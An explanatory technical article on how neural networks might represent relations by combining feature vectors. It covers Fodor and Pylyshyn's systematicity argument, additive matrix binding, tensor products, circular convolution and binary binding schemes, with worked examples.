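# Relational composition in neural networks: how models combine feature vectors to represent relations

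## Feature vectors and the problem of representing relations

A neural network performs relational composition when it combines feature vectors in a way that preserves how the things they represent relate to one another. A feature vector is a direction in the network's activation space (the space of number lists that a layer can produce) that represents one concept or property, such as "duck" or "French text". Much of the research into how language models work internally treats an activation as a sum of such vectors. The sum shows which features are present, but not whether a duck is sitting on a capybara or a capybara on a duck, a distinction that language models plainly handle. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, identified this problem and collected the mechanisms that researchers had proposed for solving it, some of them decades older than the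 models.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back. After ten layers, the vector is the token's starting vector plus ten updates, so a natural first guess is that it holds information as a sum of contributions.

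Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads, and, as Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain, each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at each position, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension d, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this). What arrives at the position is the weighted average of the values:

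Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If one key matches the query far better than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and the head in effect copies that token's value. A head might copy the identity of a direct object into the residual stream of its verb. The head uses queries and keys to select where information comes from, and values to determine what information is copied. During training, the model learns the matrices that produce all three. In models that generate text from left to right, a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

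### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode information as weighted sums of feature vectors. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas, an activation x with n dimensions is

x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where each vᵢ is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. Researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas take it to be any unit of data that is useful for later computation, so a feature may describe the input, an intermediate step or the output that the network is about to produce.

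The number of features m can exceed the number of dimensions n. Researchers call this superposition. It works because a high-dimensional space, though it has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. To read feature j, a later layer takes the inner product of x with vⱼ:

⟨x, vⱼ⟩ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summing over all i other than j

The first term is the wanted coefficient and the rest is interference. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. With 50 other features active at strength one, the interference is roughly 0.11, which is small beside a coefficient of one. With 5,000 active, it is about 1.1, which is enough to obscure the coefficient. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026)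 treats this trade-off theoretically and derives conditions on sparsity under which one layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons while later layers can still read them.

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found its definitions inconsistent. The strong version, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network (which reads a sequence step by step and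 carries a single vector forward) stores token positions in concentric layers. The weak version, that only some features are directions, has plenty of support and is very hard to refute. The difficulty of representing relations comes more from adding features together than from representing each one as a direction, since circular features can be added just as easily.

Lee and colleagues propose that a testable claim should name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. Their best example is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues examined in 2023. Linear classifiers trained on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone. They reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers when predicting whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.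 The activations had contained the information in the first experiment too, but encoded by player rather than by color.

### The basic tools

A classifier of this kind is called a probe, and researchers train it to read a property from activations, usually with a linear formula Wx + b. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues find that the literature often conflates these two claims.

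A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Researchers then search the dictionary for vectors that each respond to one recognisable thing. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one such vector responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Steering tests a vector by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. When Anthropic's researchers increased the strength of the bridge vector, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. The method's reliability depends on how well the linear picture of features holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change across layers or languages and that different features' directions are rarely exactly perpendicular.

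Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part carried information that the network uses. This is often a more informative test of binding (marking that two pieces of information belong together), because an experimenter can move an item without its supposed role, or a role without its item, and see how the output changes.

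### What a sum loses

Suppose a network represents a duck sitting on a capybara with a single vector, the sum of v_duck, v_on and v_capybara. Addition gives the same total in any order, so a capybara sitting on a duck gets the same vector. No later layer can distinguish the two scenes, because it receives the same numbers in both cases. Such a representation is a bag of features, which records the items but not how they relate.

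The same loss occurs outside language. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the example of a small network that must reverse sequences of digits. A bag of digits represents 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 identically, although the two sequences require different outputs. In vision, a network can lose information about which features belong together, rather than their order. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a network with features for colour and kind of fruit. Shown a red apple with a green pear, it activates "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and a green apple with a red pear activates the same four. The old name for this failure is the "superposition catastrophe", where superposition means overlaying the patterns for several objects, not packing more features than dimensions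 into a space.

Greff and colleagues treat the failure as part of the binding problem, which they define for artificial networks as the inability to flexibly combine information spread across the network as the context demands. The term comes from neuroscience, where it covers questions such as how the brain joins a colour to the right shape. Greff and colleagues trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. In December 2020, they blamed the binding problem for the poor generalisation of the networks of the time. Their account of how networks behave is now dated. By 2024, Russin and colleagues could argue that newer networks had plausibly learned to recombine familiar parts in new ways, though how the networks do so internally is a separate question.

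A transformer gives each token its own vector and supplies information about position, so "duck" and "capybara" don't have to share a vector when they appear in the same sentence. But the model still has to work out from the word order which animal is on top, and make the result available wherever a later prediction needs it. This often means gathering several items at one position. Zhang and McCoy, for example, analyse the vector at the full stop of a sentence because earlier work had found that it captures the content of the words before it. A plain sum at that position would fail as it does in the simple example.

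### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known argument against networks on this point predates all of these models. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued that connectionism, the 1980s programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple connected units, could not explain a basic fact about thought. They called this fact systematicity: the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might understand only one of them, since each entry is independent of the others.

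Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the two sentences have the same parts and the same rule of combination. They argued that thought is as systematic as language, so mental representations must have parts too. A node in a connectionist network has no parts. A theorist can label it "John loves the girl", but the label doesn't affect how the network runs. From this they concluded that the mind, at the level of its representations, is not a connectionist network.

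They also answered a possible reply that is now a serious hypothesis about language models. The reply represents the belief that John loves Mary as the set {+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object}. Each noun-role pair, such as "John-subject", is an atomic feature that shares nothing with the others. This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but it fails on "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which yields the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One can add finer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, but then the number of primitive features approaches the number of sentences in the language. The reply also leaves systematicity unexplained. If "John-agent" and "John-patient" have no more in common than either has with "has-a-handle", there is no reason why a mind that has one of the John features should have the other.

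Superposition weakens the complaint that there would be too many pair features, at least for simple pairs. Pairing 50,000 words with 20 roles gives a million features, and a million nearly perpendicular directions is not an unreasonable number for a large layer. A separate feature for every sentence would still be impractical. Superposition does not answer the complaint that "John-agent" and "John-patient" are unconnected, because the model would still have to learn each pair separately, however many features it could store.

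Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could handle structure, since one can build a symbol-processing machine out of network units, but they held that such a network would merely implement the classical theory. Russin and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which networks either fail to behave systematically or succeed by implementing what connectionists had hoped to replace. David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument makes no exception for networks that implement classical systems, so if it were sound, it would show that those networks fail too. Robert Hadley observed that a programmer can also make a classical system unsystematic, so symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity.

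The more constructive reply was to exhibit a mechanism. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks. More attempts followed, including Paul Smolensky's tensor products. But *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen such models in its abstract and concedes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. To meet it, a mechanism must encode an item and its role in a vector, let later computation recover both, and do this for new combinations. Even a mechanism that works in theory may be absent from the networks people train.

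If a trained network implemented roles and fillers (positions in a structure and the contents that occupy them), it would be easier to interpret, because people already know how to read such structures. So the charge that a network merely implements them is not an objection for people who want to interpret it.

### Three hypotheses and the unseen pair

Zhang and McCoy set out the options for the digit sequences, and the same options apply to sentences and scenes. A network could hold a bag of features. It could hold atomic pair features, so that the duck scene is the sum of one vector for "duck on top" and another for "capybara underneath", each learned separately. Or it could bind reusable parts systematically, computing something like

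x = b(duck, top) + b(capybara, underneath)

where b is one fixed operation that applies to every filler and every role.

A bag of features, atomic pair features and systematic binding can be hard to tell apart on familiar examples. A bag of features together with some knowledge of the world is enough for "the dog ate the biscuit", since biscuits do not eat dogs. Only reversible sentences, in which either party could play either role, show that a bag of features does not record who did what. Atomic pair features, each of which stands for one combination such as "duck on top", also pass this test, and a probe for that combination would succeed with either them or systematic binding.

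Russin and colleagues recount how the philosopher Gareth Evans separated the remaining two. He imagined a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker might know 100 separate facts, one per sentence, while another might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them. The two speakers behave identically on those 100 sentences. But if both then learn a sentence with a new name, Fz, only the second will immediately understand Gz and Hz.

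The same test applies to networks. Suppose a network's training data shows capybaras only underneath other animals, but shows many other animals in both positions. The network is then given a sentence saying that a capybara is on a duck. If it uses a bag of features, it represents both animals but not which is on top, so its answer probably depends on which arrangement was usual in training. If it relies on atomic pair features, it has no vector for "capybara on top", because no training example would have led it to form one, and it should fail on this pair while doing well on familiar ones. If it uses systematic binding, it already has a vector for the capybara and a way of marking "on top", so it should succeed the first time. An intervention that moves a duck from the bottom to the top should then also work on the capybara without refitting.

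Real results will seldom be so clear. Two atomic pair vectors that happen to become similar during training could give partial success on a new pair. A network may also bind systematically for common relations and memorise rare ones, or do different things at different layers. It is hard to be sure that a given pair is new to a language model trained on much of the public internet, which is one reason so many controlled experiments use small networks whose entire training data the experimenters generate. Systematic binding does not automatically solve the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally either. If the only roles are "subject" and "object", it too would mix up who loves and who hates. It needs roles that distinguish one clause from another, or some way of nesting one bound structure inside another.

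### The research list of 2024

Wattenberg and Viégas brought this old question into research on interpretable features. SAEs had begun to produce large catalogues of feature vectors, and their argument was that this success remains incomplete without an account of how networks combine the entries. They sorted most of the proposed mechanisms into three classes, with the warning that these do not cover every possibility:

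- Matrices: the network multiplies each item's vector by a fixed matrix that belongs to its position, then adds the results.
- Tensors: the network multiplies the vectors with one another, in the simplest case as an outer product, the table of all products of their entries.
- References across tokens: one token's vector carries something that picks out another token, such as its position or a tag that both share.

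They suspected that some of these mechanisms would fill a dictionary with several vectors for one concept (echo features) and hide other information altogether, which they called dark matter. They described their arguments as conjectural and often idealised, and added that finding no relational composition at all would itself be an important theoretical result. To settle the matter they called for eight lines of work:

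- Train toy models on tasks that require relational composition, and see which mechanism they learn.
- Build synthetic versions of the mechanisms and run feature-finding methods such as SAEs on them.
- Apply those methods to the differences between token vectors, in search of "relation features".
- Investigate shared tags: how widely networks use them, how they relate to representations of syntax, and how to locate them cheaply.
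- Look for echo features in real dictionaries, ideally by finding one linear transformation that pairs up many of them.
- Explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best vector for steering it.
- Measure relational composition through the behaviour of real models, which could reveal structure that feature-finding methods miss.
- Work out how a realistic network could implement the older multiplicative and binary schemes, and check whether any trained network does.

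## Encoding a relation inside one vector

A network can repair the plain sum by transforming each item before adding it. Let x be the vector for the animal on top and y the vector for the animal underneath. Choose two different n × n matrices, A for the top position and B for the bottom one, and represent the scene as

r = Ax + By

Additive matrix binding multiplies each feature vector by a matrix for its role and adds the results. If A is the matrix for the animal on top and B the matrix for the one underneath, a duck on a capybara becomes Av_duck + Bv_capybara. A capybara on a duck becomes Av_capybara + Bv_duck, which is a different vector for almost any choice of A and B. The result has n entries, the same number as each animal's vector. Wattenberg and Viégas found the idea under several names in earlier work. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (Gallant and Okaywe, 2013)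 develops one version into a complete scheme for encoding sentences and shows that matrices with random entries are good enough.

### Reading an item back

To find out whether the top animal has feature i, a later layer takes the inner product of r with Avᵢ:

⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ = ⟨Ax, Avᵢ⟩ + ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩

If A is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, then ⟨Ax, Avᵢ⟩ equals ⟨x, vᵢ⟩, which is what the layer would have read from x alone. The other term is interference from the bottom slot. It stays small if A and B send feature vectors in unrelated directions, as two random orthogonal matrices in a high-dimensional space do. To read the bottom animal, the layer uses Bvᵢ instead of Avᵢ.

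Even when A and B differ, combining the vectors can lose information. If A is the identity matrix (which changes nothing) and B is its negative, the duck scene becomes v_duck − v_capybara. This vector still encodes the order, but every feature the two animals share cancels out, so it no longer shows that either is an animal.

If A and B are orthogonal matrices, BAᵀ maps Avᵢ to Bvᵢ for every feature vᵢ, so the same matrix that changes "duck at the top" to "duck at the bottom" also works for a capybara. Atomic pair features don't provide a shared matrix like this.

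### How much fits

With 1,000 dimensions, random orthogonal matrices and ten active features of strength one in each slot, each unwanted feature adds a random overlap, as in ordinary superposition, typically of size 1/√1000. The squares of independent errors add, so S active features produce noise of about √(S/1000).

A single item with ten features has noise of 0.10. Two slots raise it to √(20/1000) ≈ 0.14, and ten slots raise it to √(100/1000) ≈ 0.32. A feature that is present gives a reading of about 1, but a layer usually has to check many features that are absent. If any reading above 0.5 counts as "present", then among 10,000 absent features, about 2 will be misread as present with two slots and about 570 with ten. Widening the vector to 5,000 dimensions would bring the ten-slot noise back down to 0.14.

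Gallant and Okaywe calculated the number of dimensions needed for a stricter test. They added S random vectors with entries of +1 and −1, and required each to match the sum better than any of N other vectors outside the sum. For 20 vectors against 1,000 others, 899 dimensions guarantee success at least 98.4% of the time. They estimate that 100 vectors against 100,000 others need 6,927 dimensions, and that 1,000 against a million need 90,000. The required dimension grows in proportion to S but only with the logarithm of N, so doubling S raises it much more than doubling N. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) gives cautious limits of 25, 50 and 100 items for 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, so the required dimension again grows in proportion to the number of items.

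These figures also apply to matrix binding, because a rotated random vector is still a random vector. The relevant count is the total number of active features across all slots. The figures are only a rough guide to trained networks, whose features are not random. Related features may overlap far more than they would by chance, which makes them harder to read, but training can also push apart the features that a task needs to distinguish.

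### Slots in the residual stream

Wattenberg and Viégas also write the scheme in a form closer to a transformer:

r = x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + … + A_k y_k

Here x is what a token's vector already contains, and each matrix defines a slot into which the network writes information from elsewhere. Every slot can use all n dimensions of the vector, so someone looking for a block of the residual stream reserved for "subject" might find nothing even if the network stores subjects reliably.

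When an attention head attends to token j, it adds W_h tⱼ to the residual stream at the position it attends from. W_h is the product of the head's value matrix and an output matrix that maps the result back to the residual stream's dimension. If one head always attends from a verb to its subject and another from the verb to its object, the verb's vector contains W₁t_subject + W₂t_object, which has the form of additive matrix binding.

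Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the match is not exact. A single head's matrix has low rank, so it discards most directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, a head typically passes on only 128 dimensions. Features can still be read back if the matrix roughly preserves their length, but they are packed into a smaller space. Ten features in a random 128-dimensional subspace interfere at about √(10/128) ≈ 0.28, compared with 0.05 in the full 4,096 dimensions. A trained head can reduce this interference by keeping only a few useful features, but it then stores only part of the item.

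Layer normalisation, one of the nonlinear steps between layers, rescales the whole vector, so the strength of a reading from one slot depends on what the other slots contain. The matrices of different heads also need not be nearly orthogonal or far from the identity. A head whose matrix is close to the identity adds the subject's features to the verb's almost unchanged, which gives the plain sum again.

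Another difference is that the matrix belongs to the head rather than the role. If a head divides its attention equally between the duck and the capybara, it writes W_h(½t_duck + ½t_capybara), which doesn't show which animal came first. The head's matrix can label an animal's position only if the attention weights select the right animal.

### Trees

A matrix can act on a vector that is already the result of binding, which makes nested structures possible. Choose two random matrices, M₁ for a left branch and M₂ for a right branch, and represent a node with children c₁ and c₂ as

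r = M₁c₁ + M₂c₂

A child may be a word or another node. The English word "unlockable", an example from Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, has two trees. One is [un [lock able]], "impossible to lock", and the other is [[un lock] able], "possible to unlock". Writing u, l and a for the vectors of the three parts, the encodings are

[un [lock able]] = M₁u + M₂M₁l + M₂M₂a

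[[un lock] able] = M₁M₁u + M₁M₂l + M₂a

Each part's vector is multiplied by a product of matrices that encodes its route from the top of the tree. The route to "lock" is right then left in one tree, and left then right in the other. "Lock" contributes different vectors to the two trees only because M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ are generally different matrices. To check whether "lock" sits at the right-then-left position, a reader takes the inner product of the tree's vector with M₂M₁l.

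Noise grows quickly with the depth of the tree. With one feature per leaf in 1,000 dimensions, a full binary tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves and noise of about 0.18. At depth 10, there are 1,024 leaves and the noise is about 1, as large as the signal.

Gallant and Okaywe describe this mechanism as a variant of their own scheme, calling the matrices "Left" and "Right", though Wattenberg and Viégas had not found it stated explicitly in the literature. Wattenberg and Viégas connect it to Tree-RNNs, networks popular before transformers that computed a sentence's vector by combining the vectors of its parts up a parse tree. The mechanism is a Tree-RNN without the nonlinear steps. They also point out that a transformer could build something similar for small trees of fixed depth, since attention heads can attend to grammatically related words.

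Gallant and Okaywe's main scheme uses just one matrix, M, and applies it repeatedly. A network holds a vector V, multiplies it by M at each step and adds the next phrase. After three phrases it holds

V = M²(the + smart + girl) + M(saw) + (the + gray + elephant)

Each phrase also gets tags for its role and length. Within a phrase, the word vectors are simply added, on the theory that a reader can still understand words out of order, as in "girl smart the". If M is a random matrix with entries of +1 and −1, each multiplication lengthens a vector by a factor of about 32 in 1,000 dimensions, so the oldest phrase would dominate the rest. The recommended fix is to rescale after each step. An orthogonal M avoids the problem.

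Only some questions about V can be answered linearly. The inner product of V with (I + M + M²)v_girl, where I is the identity, tests whether "girl" appears in any of the phrases. Testing whether "smart" describes "girl" requires scoring the two words together at each level and taking the highest score, because adding the scores over the levels would give the same total whether or not the words belonged to the same phrase. A linear probe for which words are present could therefore succeed on such a representation while a linear probe for who is smart failed.

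### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, took a different route, partly as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Where additive matrix binding gives each position its own matrix, he gave each position its own vector. He analysed a structure into roles and fillers, assigned a vector to each, and bound a filler f to a role r by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. The result, written f ⊗ r, is a table with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

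T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), show how this preserves order. The verb contributes the same matrix to both, so we can leave it out. Let cats = (2, 1), dogs = (1, 3), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). In the table below, semicolons separate matrix rows.

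| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the two nouns | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Noun ⊗ subject | [2 0; 1 0] | [1 0; 3 0] |
| Noun ⊗ object | [1 1; 3 3] | [2 2; 1 1] |
| Tensor product representation T | [3 1; 4 3] | [3 2; 4 1] |

The multiplication ties each noun to its role. Adding the role vectors to the plain sum instead would not distinguish the two sentences, because both contain the same two roles and would give (5, 5).

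Unbinding recovers the noun in a given role. For each role i we need an unbinding vector uᵢ whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other. Then

T uᵢ = Σ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

The unbinding vector for the subject role is (1, −1), since (1, −1)·(1, 0) = 1 and (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. Multiplying [3 1; 4 3] by it gives (2, 1), the vector for cats. Multiplying [3 2; 4 1] by it gives (1, 3), the vector for dogs. Multiplying by the object's unbinding vector, (0, 1), gives the other noun in each case.

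Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. He also considered a shortcut in which the network unbinds with the role vector itself, which saves it from computing a separate set of vectors. This works, up to a scale factor, if the roles are perpendicular. Otherwise the filler of role j intrudes on the answer for role i with relative weight

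(rⱼ · rᵢ) / ‖rᵢ‖²

In the example, the role vectors overlap so much that the shortcut fails badly. Unbinding the subject with (1, 0) gives (3, 4), an equal mixture of cats and dogs, so the sentence's order is lost again.

Someone who doesn't know the role vectors cannot recover the nouns from T alone, because the same matrix, [3 1; 4 3], also encodes fillers (3, 4) and (1, 3) in roles (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) studies the problem of finding both objects and their attributes given only the sum green ⊗ circle + blue ⊗ triangle. Interpretability researchers often start with only the sum, too.

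The same work describes attention as binding keys to values and adding up the results. Without the softmax, the resemblance is exact, because a head's output, Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q), equals (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ)q. Values act as fillers, keys as roles and the query as the unbinding vector. The softmax reduces intrusion from keys that match the query less well. But an ordinary attention head keeps its keys and values at separate tokens, so it doesn't have to store their tensor product in a single token's vector.

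### What the tensor product costs and buys

The number of entries in a tensor product is the product of the two vectors' dimensions, so binding a 1,000-dimensional filler to a 10-dimensional role produces 10,000 entries. Each level of nesting multiplies the size again by the role's dimension. In a left/right tree with two-dimensional roles and the same 1,000-dimensional fillers, a leaf at depth 5 needs 32,000 entries.

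With perpendicular roles, the tensor product's slots do not interfere. Unbinding one of ten slots, each holding ten features, leaves only the noise among that slot's own features, √(10/1000) = 0.10. Additive matrix binding has noise of 0.32 for ten slots in 1,000 dimensions, so the tensor product's advantage in this comparison comes from its extra dimensions. Given the same 10,000 dimensions as the tensor product, additive binding also has noise of √(100/10,000) = 0.10.

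The tensor product does make similarity systematic. The inner product of two bindings is the product of two simpler ones:

(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ s) = (f · g)(r · s)

If "cat" is similar to "dog", then "cat as subject" is similar to "dog as subject" to the same degree, so whatever a later layer learns about one will partly apply to the other. If two roles are perpendicular, the vectors for the same word in those roles have an inner product of zero. But "John-agent" and "John-patient" are still more closely related than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, because unbinding recovers the same John from both.

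Smolensky showed that most earlier connectionist representations of structure were special cases of the tensor product representation. If each role vector is one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the tensor product copies the filler into a separate block of units for each role. If the fillers are one-hot too, each filler-role pair has its own unit. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, used this arrangement for its input, which had seven letter positions, each with its own unit for every letter.

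The choice of roles can matter more than the binding operation. Suppose a network must hold the letter pairs ab and cd at the same time. With roles for first and second position, it stores

a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ + c ⊗ r₁ + d ⊗ r₂

which is also the sum for ad and cb. The sentences about John, Mary, Bill and Sally fail in the same way. Additive matrix binding has the problem too, because Aa + Bb + Ac + Bd is equally ambiguous, and no cleverer choice of A and B would help. One of Smolensky's solutions is to define a role by its neighbour, so that a fills the role "followed by b" and c fills "followed by d". The sum a ⊗ r_b + c ⊗ r_d differs from a ⊗ r_d + c ⊗ r_b, and the pairs stay apart.

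Wattenberg and Viégas present an outer product, r = xyᵀ, that binds two items directly to each other, with no separate role. Multiplying r by y returns x, scaled by the squared length of y. Recovering one item therefore requires already knowing the other.

### Circular convolution

Researchers looked for substitutes for the tensor product because its vectors grow in size. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes a family of schemes, called vector symbolic architectures, that descend from the tensor product and keep its main advantages without letting the vectors grow. It notes that later work made little use of the original tensor product.

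Tony Plate's version, holographic reduced representations, uses circular convolution. For two vectors with D entries, numbered from 0,

(x ∗ y)ⱼ = Σₖ xₖ yⱼ₋ₖ

where the index j − k wraps around, so that −1 means the last entry. With x = (1, 2, 0) and y = (0, 1, 3), the entries are

- 1·0 + 2·3 + 0·1 = 6
- 1·1 + 2·0 + 0·3 = 1
- 1·3 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 5

The outer product of x and y is a table of nine entries. Convolution sums the entries along each of the table's three diagonals, which wrap around its edges, and gives (6, 1, 5). This bound vector is the same size as x and y, so a network can bind it again.

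Convolution is commutative: x ∗ y equals y ∗ x. It therefore can't record order by binding two items directly, and needs role vectors. Gallant and Okaywe give the example of "Mary loves pizza":

(actor ∗ Mary) + (verb ∗ loves) + (object ∗ pizza)

To find the actor, one convolves the sum with an approximate inverse of the actor vector, which is the same vector with its indices reversed. For random vectors, this gives Mary plus noise from the imperfect inverse and the other two pairs. A cleanup step then compares the result with every known vector and chooses the best match. The scheme saves space in the vector but needs a stored vocabulary to identify the filler. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds the same tradeoff in every member of the family, since adding vectors loses information and the reader retrieves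 an item by measuring its similarity to the sum.

The binding operation affects how much a vector can hold. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) tested this by binding 2 to 50 random role-filler pairs, adding them, and trying to recover the fillers from vectors of up to 1,156 dimensions. Sparse binary schemes had held plain sums about as efficiently as a version of Plate's scheme that uses complex numbers, but they needed more dimensions once the items were bound in pairs.

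Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, looked for the best operation among those that compute each entry of the result as a weighted sum of products xᵢyⱼ of the two input vectors' entries. When they optimised the weights numerically, they got an operation based on octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. With many stored pairs, however, random weights did as well as octonions or the earlier schemes. If that carries over to trained networks, a network would not need to learn a particular elegant formula, and an investigator should not expect to find one.

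### Binary binding

Other members of the family use vectors of zeros and ones. One way to bind an ordered pair is

r = x ⊕ P(y)

where P is a fixed rearrangement of the entries and ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Let x = 1010 and y = 1100, and let P move every bit one place to the right, with the last bit wrapping round to the front. Then P(y) = 0110 and r = 1100. Given y, a reader computes r ⊕ P(y) = 1010 and has x back. Given x, the reader computes r ⊕ x = 0110 and reverses P to get y. Swapping the two items gives 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001, so the order counts. Without P it would not, and binding a vector to itself would always give zeros.

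To store several pairs, a network has to combine the bound vectors in a way that lets it undo the binding. Majority vote allows this for an odd number of vectors, because flipping the same bit in all of them also flips the majority. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes combine vectors with a threshold of this kind. Logical OR, the obvious way to take a union of binary features, does not generally allow the binding to be undone. For single bits, (1 OR 0) ⊕ 1 is 0, but (1 ⊕ 1) OR (0 ⊕ 1) is 1.

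Unbinding a majority vote over three random pairs gives a vector that agrees with the right answer on 75% of its bits, while an unrelated vector agrees on about 50%. With 101 pairs, the agreement falls to about 54%. At 1,000 bits, chance agreement varies by about 1.6 percentage points, so in a large vocabulary many wrong candidates would match as well as the right one. At 10,000 bits, it varies by 0.5 points, and the right answer stands out. The method therefore needs very long vectors, a drawback that Wattenberg and Viégas also note.

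### How matrix and tensor binding are related

Slot matrices and tensor products look like rival hypotheses about what a network does, but the version of the tensor product that researchers fit to trained networks overlaps heavily with additive matrix binding. McCoy and colleagues use what they call a linearly transformed tensor product representation. They sum the tables as usual, then multiply by a matrix W and add a constant vector:

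W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here vec stacks the columns of a table into one long vector. W allows for a network stretching, rotating or compressing the representation without changing its underlying organisation.

For a single pair, the first column of f ⊗ r is f multiplied by r[1], the first entry of the role vector. The second column is f multiplied by r[2], and so on. Divide W into blocks W₁, W₂, …, one for each column. Then

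W vec(f ⊗ r) = r[1]W₁f + r[2]W₂f + … = A_r f

where A_r = Σₚ r[p]Wₚ. Binding to a given role is therefore multiplication by a matrix, and that matrix depends linearly on the role vector. A whole structure becomes Σ A_{rᵢ} fᵢ plus a constant, which is additive matrix binding.

The compressed schemes fit the same formula. For a fixed role vector, circular convolution multiplies the filler by a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of the reversed role vector. If we write binary 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, XOR becomes entry-by-entry multiplication, so binding to a fixed role just flips the signs of some of the filler's entries. This partly addresses Wattenberg and Viégas's concern that tensor schemes do not obviously map onto deep learning architectures. If a head or layer always writes to the same role, an ordinary weight matrix can do the binding, and the network needs to multiply two activations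 only when the role varies.

The derivation also works in reverse when the roles are linearly independent. Take any slot matrices A₁, …, A_k, and let u₁, …, u_k be the unbinding vectors of the k roles. Set

Wₚ = Σⱼ uⱼ[p] Aⱼ

The matrix for role i is then

A_{rᵢ} = Σₚ rᵢ[p] Σⱼ uⱼ[p] Aⱼ = Σⱼ (rᵢ · uⱼ) Aⱼ = Aᵢ

so a tensor product representation with independent roles can reproduce any set of slot matrices. It makes no claim about a network that additive matrix binding does not already make.

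It says more when the roles share structure. Suppose a network builds the role "subject of the main clause" by adding a vector for "subject" to a vector for "main clause", and does the same for objects and subordinate clauses. There are four roles, and their matrices must satisfy

A_main subject + A_subordinate object = A_main object + A_subordinate subject

Estimates of three of these matrices are enough to predict the fourth, and the prediction may be wrong. Additive matrix binding alone doesn't allow this prediction. However, the shared structure means that the four role vectors are no longer independent, so exact unbinding is no longer guaranteed. For example, a noun that is both main subject and subordinate object gives exactly the same sum as the same noun as main object and subordinate subject.

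A similar argument applies to the fillers. If they are one-hot, A_r f selects one column of A_r. Each column can be anything, so each filler-role pair has its own unrelated vector, and the representation reduces to atomic pair features. The same happens whenever the filler vectors are linearly independent, since W can absorb the change of basis. A tensor product representation goes beyond a list of pairs only if its fillers share structure too, for example if "cat" and "dog" share a component that every role transforms in the same way.

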